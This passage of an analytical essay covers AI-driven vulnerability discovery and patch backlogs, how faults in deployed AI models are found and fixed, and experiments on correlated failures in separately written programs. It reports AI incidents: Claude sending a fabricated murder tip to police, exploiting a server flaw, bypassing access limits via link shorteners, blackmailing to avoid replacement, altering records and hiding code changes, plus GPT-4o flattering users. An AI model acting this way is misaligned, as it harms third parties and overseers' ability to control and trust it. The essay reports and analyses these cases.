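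In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. The researchers ran many copies at once and told each to focus on a different file, so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

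The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted internet connections. Triggering it took a combination of numbers that normal internet traffic never contains, so more years of ordinary use would probably not have revealed it. OpenBSD's developers added the feature containing the flaw in 1998, the year both OpenBSD studies begin. The flaw was therefore present for most or all of the period they cover, but neither study could count it because nobody had found it. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

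The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. For years, testers had fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated files to see whether it would crash, a method known as fuzzing. The original mistake dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical, but all the fuzzing and human review since 2010 had missed it.

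Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Shi and colleagues' total for Firefox averages about 180 a year. The two counts may follow different rules, but one round of searching seems to have found about 18 months' worth of flaws in a browser that had been getting safer.

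Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' findings. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. The evidence is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. By May, six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real vulnerabilities and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. If the rest were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be of high or critical severity.

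Later checks gave similar results. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings of all severities that Claude models had produced, or about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a confirmed finding can also be one that somebody had already reported or that the people who maintain the project don't intend to fix. The 94.2% therefore measures how often the models were right that a flaw existed, not how often they found something new and important.

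Some programs may be running low on serious flaws. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use, were unimpressed by the results when Mythos Preview searched it for vulnerabilities. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) recounts that the search produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities, which hours of checking reduced to one of low severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that, in a later batch of 34, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Of 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. That is reassuring so far, though attackers had not had long to use the others and might have done so without anyone noticing.

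Most of the software in the project, though, still had many serious flaws after decades of heavy use, and a better searcher found them within weeks. Heavy use still mattered, because Anthropic and its partners chose these programs for their importance. Users' testing may do less to make a popular program safer than their dependence on it, which makes someone willing to pay for a proper search.

There is also little reason to think that this search found everything. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. If the next generation of models searches the same programs and finds very little, that will be much stronger evidence that the programs are running out of flaws than any decline in reports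 from human searchers.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem was harder than understanding it. Anthropic now describes the opposite, with AI models finding flaws faster than people can check, report and repair them. By 22 May, it had reported 530 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Many of the reports were recent, and it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already overloaded, partly because other people were sending them poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers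 only flaws that maintainers had already patched, the rest will take longer.

The table compares Anthropic's totals for open-source flaws of all severities. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
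| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived. Some of the backlog will never need a patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will turn out to be false alarms.

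VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes. It says that between early September and early November Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes. According to Cornelißen, the totals differ because the 217 covers entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither total includes fixes that Glasswing's partners have made in their own products, so more flaws have been fixed than either shows. Either way, findings grew much faster than fixes.

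VulnCheck also cites the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. This seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw.

Smaller efforts have had more success getting flaws fixed. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that used AI to find flaws in the core of Linux. The team sent 59 reports, and the project had accepted 38 fixes by November. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI search of open-source projects, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He credits this to checking each finding carefully before reporting it. These projects differ too much from Glasswing for a fair comparison, but they suggest that a maintainer can do more with a few well-checked reports than with hundreds of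 uncertain ones.

It also helps if the people who receive a report own the code and have paid staff to repair it. Anthropic says that in three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. That is over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by the same date.

A patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft disclosed a serious vulnerability in Windows and released a patch. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through machines whose owners had not installed the patch, costing an estimated $8 billion in lost working time. Installing every update immediately has risks too, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed in 2024.

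*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from Verizon, a telecoms company, on vulnerabilities that attackers were already using. Before Mythos Preview existed, the share of these that organisations fully fixed had already fallen from 38% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Over the same period, the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations left untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

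The cause seems to be a rise in the number of cases, not slower work by security teams. Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's report, found that the median time to deal with a case stayed at nine days while the number of cases rose by 78%, from about 296 million to 527 million. Sistany concludes that teams dealt with each case they reached about as quickly as before but reached a smaller share of them.

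AI can write patches too, and Sistany reports that recent research systems produce a plausible repair for more than 80% of the flaws in some tests. But those tests use flaws that people already understand well. Sistany argues that most of the cost of a repair comes from making sure that it breaks nothing, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to upgrade. He admits that nobody has published the cost data needed to settle this.

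He also expects the flaws that remain to be worse than average. Teams usually start with the easy repairs and put off flaws in a program's basic design, which are hard to fix because so much else depends on that design. For the same reason, such flaws can be especially useful to attackers. Although some very dangerous flaws take only a few lines of code to fix, a company that has repaired 60% of its known flaws may have removed much less than 60% of the danger.

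Cheap searching also changes Rescorla's calculation. In 2004, people could reasonably hope that attackers might never find an obscure flaw if nobody mentioned it. Anthropic expects models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available, and an attacker with such a model could find many of the same flaws for a few thousand dollars. As p_r approaches one, publishing a flaw with its fix becomes better than keeping quiet, however much damage the resulting attacks do. But for a flaw with no fix yet, a higher p_r only means that an attacker is more likely to find it while the maintainers work through their backlog.

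## Whether faults found in deployed AI models get reported and repaired

Companies that run AI models can deliver a correction to most of their customers without any effort on the customers' part, because the model runs on servers that the company or a partner controls. A volunteer who fixes open-source software has to hope that people install the new version. But the volunteer can make the fix by changing a few lines of code, and a model's weights contain no faulty lines to change. The company also has to find out that something is wrong before it can start on a correction.

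### Who notices a failure

A single wrong answer can go unnoticed. When failures are frequent, users start to complain, but their complaints can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long documents. At first it affected 0.8% of requests, and Anthropic could not distinguish the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Then a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

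Meanwhile, a second bug was putting occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. The bugs affected different models at different rates, so the complaints looked random. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules of the kind a hospital would want also made the failures harder to investigate, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

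Six months after Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks of its live systems, users complained again, this time about the quality of Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three overlapping changes. Anthropic had reduced the amount of reasoning Claude did by default, introduced a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. Anthropic again had trouble telling the first reports from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. According to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, the deletion bug passed every check because it appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle.

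All six faults were in the software and settings around the model. An engineer who finds the change that caused one can undo it, so these should have been the easy ones to fix.

Users can also like a model's faults. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

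The same preference skewed the company's checks. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' approval. A larger trial might not have helped, since it would have measured the same misleading approval more precisely. Within two days of the full release, though, OpenAI concluded from feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong.

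Some failures have no user to notice them. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. The tip therefore did not harm the investigation, but nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to complain about it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

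The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

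A company can search its own records instead of waiting for complaints, but the search can miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three, but it had overlooked some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious as the first four. Anthropic published that result on 9 September and discovered the police tip on 28 September. The two findings are consistent because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in, but a clean result covers only the kind of failure people were looking for.

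### Where a report can go

A hospital doctor who traces a late diagnosis to the model still has to work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

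Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model version and which product the person was using to repair a flaw. Most forms ask only for the model's name. The doctor may not know even the name if the hospital bought the product from another firm.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when rival models plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who discovers a fault in five companies' models may therefore have to report it five times, and if they stop after one, the fault remains in the other four models. The survey concludes that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its equivalent for software.

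FLARE-AI, a proposed remedy, is an online form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped develop it. Its designers have tried it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The system keeps no copies of reports by default, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

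The project builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), which called for standard reports, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a better way to distribute reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that disclosure centres could let organisations subscribe to reports by topic. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model. A firm that sells hospitals a product built on Llama could do the same, and would then learn of a fault in the base model before its customers ran into it.

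Some US states now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028.

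These laws probably won't get many everyday faults reported. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so neither the misrouted requests nor the police tip seems to qualify. The time limit for reporting also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and in Philadelphia 72 of the 81 days had passed by then.

### Why there is no line to correct

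An engineer repairing ordinary software can usually trace a failure to the instructions that caused it. A language model has billions of weights, and a large share of them contribute to any given answer. No separate group of weights controls how the model handles postscripts, so the developer has to correct the fault by collecting letters with postscripts and training the model on them.

A little calculus shows why this also affects other letters. Let s(a) be the score that the model gives to the right clinic for letter a. Training nudges the weights in the direction that raises this score fastest, called the gradient and written ∇s(a), by a small amount η. The score for the right clinic on some other letter b then changes by approximately

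η × ∇s(a) · ∇s(b)

The dot product at the end is positive if the two letters call for similar changes to the weights, and negative if they call for opposing ones. If b also has a postscript, the product will probably be positive and the repair will carry over. Developers depend on this because they can't train on every postscript a doctor might write. But if b instead has a standard legal notice below the signature, which the model was right to ignore, the product may be negative, in which case the same training step makes the model worse at reading b. The developer can add letters with legal notices to the training examples, but has to think of them first.

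The developer also needs to reproduce a failure to check the repair. Because models choose words partly at random, the same prompt may fail once and then work. If it fails one time in 100, an engineer needs about 300 attempts without a failure after the repair to be 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen below 1% (by the rule of three).

Even faults in ordinary code can be hard to track down when they affect random choices. The bug that discarded likely words could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but undid the related code change there as a precaution. An earlier repair had helped to cause the bug. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a similar problem. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a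 deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding.

### Instructions, filters and retraining

The quickest way to change a model's behaviour is to add an instruction to the system prompt, a text that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI did this late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, to reduce the flattery while it prepared to bring back the old version. However, the instruction applies to all conversations, including those without the fault. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited final answers to 100 words. It looked harmless in internal tests, but devtake reports that when Anthropic ran further tests after users complained, it found that the instruction had reduced quality by 3%.

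Another option is to leave the fault in the model and add a filter that checks each answer and blocks the bad ones, but the filter also makes mistakes. If a fault causes 1,000 failures a day in a product with a billion daily uses, a filter that catches 99% of failures but wrongly blocks one good answer in a thousand would stop 990 failures and about a million good answers each day. That may be acceptable for keeping weapons instructions from the public, but not for correcting clumsy summaries. An output filter also can't catch the postscript fault, because an answer such as "dermatology, routine" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A hospital would do better to have a simple program send every letter with text below the signature to a clerk.

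Developers can also limit what a model can do. After discovering the police tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and cut off Claude's internet access in all internal tests. Such limits work immediately, whatever the model has learned, but customers who want an AI agent to use websites for them can't cut off its internet access.

Retraining is the only one of these methods that changes the model itself, and it is slow. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless fault that persisted through several models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. No test score fell, and nothing pointed to a particular change as the cause. OpenAI eventually found that training for a "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, had caused the habit by unintentionally rewarding such metaphors.

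By then the habit had spread beyond that personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a habit when developers reuse a model's answers as training data. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so it had the same habit. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its programming tool.

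Retraining may also fix a behaviour in one setting but not in another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes tests in which Claude operated ordinary computer programs. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse in these tests that were rare or absent in text conversations, and concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when Claude was operating programs. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results.

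There has been more progress on blackmail. In earlier laboratory tests, Claude threatened to reveal people's secrets to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's statement that newer models no longer do this. But in more recent case studies, Anthropic describes AI agents altering records, hiding a change to some code and mislabelling a transcript. These cases suggest that training a model out of one kind of misconduct may leave related kinds in place, though they don't show that the blackmail repair failed, because they come from different tests.

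### How long the repairs took

The table lists the cases with known dates. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the dates for the change in Claude's default reasoning.

| Fault | Began | Affected | How the company found it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | Feedback and monitoring | About 5 days |
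| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | Complaints | 30 days to the first fix |
| Stray foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | A small share of users | Complaints | 8 days |
| Discarded words | Late August 2025 | Haiku 3.5 and probably others | Investigation and complaints | About 10 to 18 days |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Claude Code | Complaints | 34 days |
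| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Idle Claude Code sessions | Complaints | 15 days |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | Claude Code | Complaints and tests | 4 days |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | One police website | Internal review | 72 days to discovery |

The figure for ChatGPT's users comes from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The table omits faults that nobody has found and faults that companies have not disclosed, so typical repairs may take longer than those in the table.

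Most of the repairs undid a recent change. That is fast and fairly safe, because the company already knows how the earlier version behaves. It doesn't work for a fault that every version has had. If the hospitals' model has always overlooked postscripts, its developer has no version without the fault to go back to.

Fixes reach users faster when a company runs the model centrally. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about 24 hours, whereas many owners of ordinary software never install a patch. But a fix doesn't always reach all of a model's users at the same time. Anthropic first deployed its fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September. Customers using Claude directly or through Google's cloud all had it by 16 September, but customers of Amazon's cloud were still waiting when Anthropic published its account. People who download a model and run it themselves have to replace it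 themselves to get a fix.

### Learning through release

OpenAI used the GPT-4o episode to support its view that deployment helps with safety. It argued that tests can't anticipate every problem and that real use helps to reveal subtle ones, such as a change in tone. The company also learned that many users had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a priority. Testing the model alone could not have shown this. Anthropic likewise credits users' reports and examples with helping it to isolate the bugs of 2025.

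So the companies did learn things from release that they had missed before. The argument for releasing gradually is even stronger, since fewer people suffer while the company learns. The one-in-a-million fault that caused about 14,100 failures in a product with a billion daily uses would cause only about 240 if 1% of users had the new version. But the first report would take ten days, on average, instead of a few hours.

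OpenAI ran a small trial of the flattering GPT-4o before its full release, which took two days. Anthropic also tries changes on small groups first, but these trials failed to stop the faults at either company. To catch such faults, a company would have to wait long enough for rare failures to appear and measure something better than whether users seem pleased. OpenAI's planned changes include tests for flattery, an extra trial phase for volunteers and more weight for testers' doubts. These changes address the mistakes it made in April 2025, but it may again have no test for the next fault.

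### What the next model inherits

By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name, so good reports about it from that period were about several different models.

Frequent replacement limits how many faults people can find in each version. If a model has N uses a day for T days, the chance that someone reports a particular fault in that time is

1 − e^(−N × p × d × T)

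where p is the chance that one use triggers the fault and d is the detection probability. Suppose the hospitals replace their model every ten weeks, and doctors report one misdirected letter in a hundred. With 100,000 letters a day, a fault that affects one letter in 10,000 will almost certainly come to light before the model is replaced. For one letter in 100,000, the chance is about 50%, and for one in a million it is only 7%. If the next model has the same fault, the reports can go on accumulating, but only if somebody realises that complaints about two versions have the same cause.

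Some of what people learn from the old model is still useful, because its known failures make good tests for the new one and much of the surrounding software may stay the same. Faults can also persist, as the goblins did from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. A clean record is less likely to carry over. If a hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that an update has introduced a fault that misdirects one letter in a thousand, it should expect at least one letter in 100,000 to be misdirected on average, even if the old model had sorted a billion letters perfectly.

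The hospital could ask to stay on the old version while doctors checked the new one. The hospital would need a month to receive the 3,000 letters required to rule out a failure rate above about one in a thousand, and would have to keep using the old model, with its known faults, in the meantime. A thousand hospitals that pooled their results could finish in a day by checking three letters each. That would be enough to catch a fault that affects all of them equally, but a children's hospital would still need to check its own letters.

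## Experiments on whether separately made systems fail together

A hospital that can't wait for its supplier to repair a fault could send each letter to three models from different companies and act on the majority's answer. If each model misdirected one letter in a thousand and their failures were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million. Eckhardt and Lee showed why independence is unlikely: some inputs are hard for everyone. Engineers have been running experiments on ordinary software since the 1980s to find out how much this matters in practice.

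In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same job and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs for signalling. Some advocates hoped that voting would make thorough testing of each program unnecessary. The approach assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

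### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 programs to one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

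Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs from each run with those of a trusted reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs were equivalent to about twenty years of real use.

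Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs made at least two programs fail together, and two of those inputs made eight fail.

Some of these coincidences would have happened by chance. Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how likely two or more programs were to fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to the software engineering blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). A count with that average would normally vary by about 11 either way. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, the gap between the observed and expected counts divided by this normal variation, was 100.51. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

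About half of the faults found in the experiment involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed.

But programs with the same fault don't always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases. This fault made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused joint failures on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson also reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of the programs, could make them fail on the same inputs. Shared faults are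 therefore a poor guide to how often programs will fail together.

Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students had dismissed their experiment as a classroom exercise. The critics argued that the programmers would have removed most of the faults before the test if they had followed a more rigorous process. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. A NASA-led group had also tested 20 programs, developed by a method much closer to the critics', and had rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

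Another criticism was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the programs make the same mistake, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted any two failures on the same input. They repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 outputs and got the same results.

Voting helped a great deal in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from its data that a single program failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that a vote would have failed about once. Voting therefore prevented about 95% of failures, but more than thirty times as many remained as would have if the programs had failed independently.

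### The same job for AI coding agents

In 2026, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and run programs. They asked each of 23 models for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case entry test and were then tested on a million random inputs. The table compares the results with those of 1986. All failure counts are per million inputs, and the last row is the author's own calculation.

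| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

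The AI-written programs seem closer to independence mainly because the worst one failed so often that its failures would have coincided with many of the others' by chance. Together, the programs had about four times the expected number of joint failures, instead of ten times. Without the worst program, the expected number falls to about 31, but the others still failed together on at least 419 inputs.

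Most of those joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary if the points form a long, flat triangle. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages, and many of their programs failed on the same inputs. The entry test was unlikely to catch it, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 tests.

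Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared faults to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. Better wording can remove an ambiguity. For example, the specification doesn't make clear how to measure certain angles, and two reasonable methods can give different results in borderline cases. But the circle condition has only one right answer, and a clearer description would help only if the person writing it foresaw the mistake. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults in their experiment came from the specification. According to Shape of Code, no published study is known to measure how much a shared specification contributes to shared faults.

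Voting did help the AI-written programs. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that 11,844 of them never failed. However, 10,296 of the groups contained at least two programs that had never failed on their own, so the majority could not have been wrong. The other 7,000 groups are a better test of whether different faults cancel out, and 1,548 of them (22%) never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each on average, almost as often as a single program with the circle fault.

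Much of the fall in average failures, from 387 to 131, came from outvoting the worst program. Discarding that program would have reduced the average for single programs to about 173.

A vote among three AI-written programs also failed more often, on average, than a vote among three of the students' programs, even though the AI-written programs were individually more reliable. The two experiments used different reference programs and test inputs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that voting helps little when one common mistake causes most of the failures. Newer models may not make that mistake, since none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the entry test failed on any of the million inputs.

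### Which kind of variety helps

Results from one specification may not apply to others. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more. In about two-thirds of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than would be expected if they failed independently. The overlap was greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows.

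On average, 88% of single programs passed every test. A vote among three raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. To judge whether this was a good result, Nogueira and colleagues compared the improvement with what independent failures would have produced. Suppose that a single program solves 88% of problems and that voting would raise this to 93% if failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 90%, it has achieved two of the five possible points, which gives a score of 0.4. The actual scores for votes among three were:

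| What the programs had in common or mixed | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and mixing prompts made very little difference. Hospitals that buy different products built on one base model may therefore still see them fail together, if the products differ mainly in the instructions their suppliers added. These results come from contest problems rather than referral letters, but there is no obvious reason to expect instructions to create much more variety in medicine.

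The choice of models mattered too. The best-matched pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.59 in votes among three and 0.69 in votes among five. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its programs passed the basic tests, while the most reliable mixture solved 97%. Someone who knows which model is best may therefore do better using it alone, but a hospital may not know which model is best for its own letters.

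Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had made the same basic error of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, without examining how its contents were arranged. Programs can therefore seem more varied in tests than they are.

The estimate of how much failures would overlap if they were independent assumes that all tests within a group are equally hard, so some of the excess overlap comes from some tests being harder than others. The study also left out the largest models. The stronger models it included shared fewer failures with the others, so newer models might gain more from voting. But the problems were short and precisely specified, and Nogueira and colleagues expect independence to be even harder to achieve in larger systems.

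### A ceiling on combining models

Voting is not the only way to combine models. A router sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and turns to a better one if the first seems unsure. Chen points out that all these methods have the same limit if they have to choose one of the models' answers. When every model is wrong, there is no right answer to choose. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed

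1 − co-failure rate

For example, if every available model misdirects the same 5% of letters, no method of choosing among the models' answers can get more than 95% right. Choosing this way can improve on a hospital's best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of letters that every model gets wrong. The limit doesn't apply to a system that can write a new answer or ask a clerk for help.

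Developers often measure how similar models are by the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The table below, which adapts an example from Chen's proof, shows why this average does not determine the co-failure rate. Two groups of three models each answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong models in group A | Wrong models in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
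| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 |

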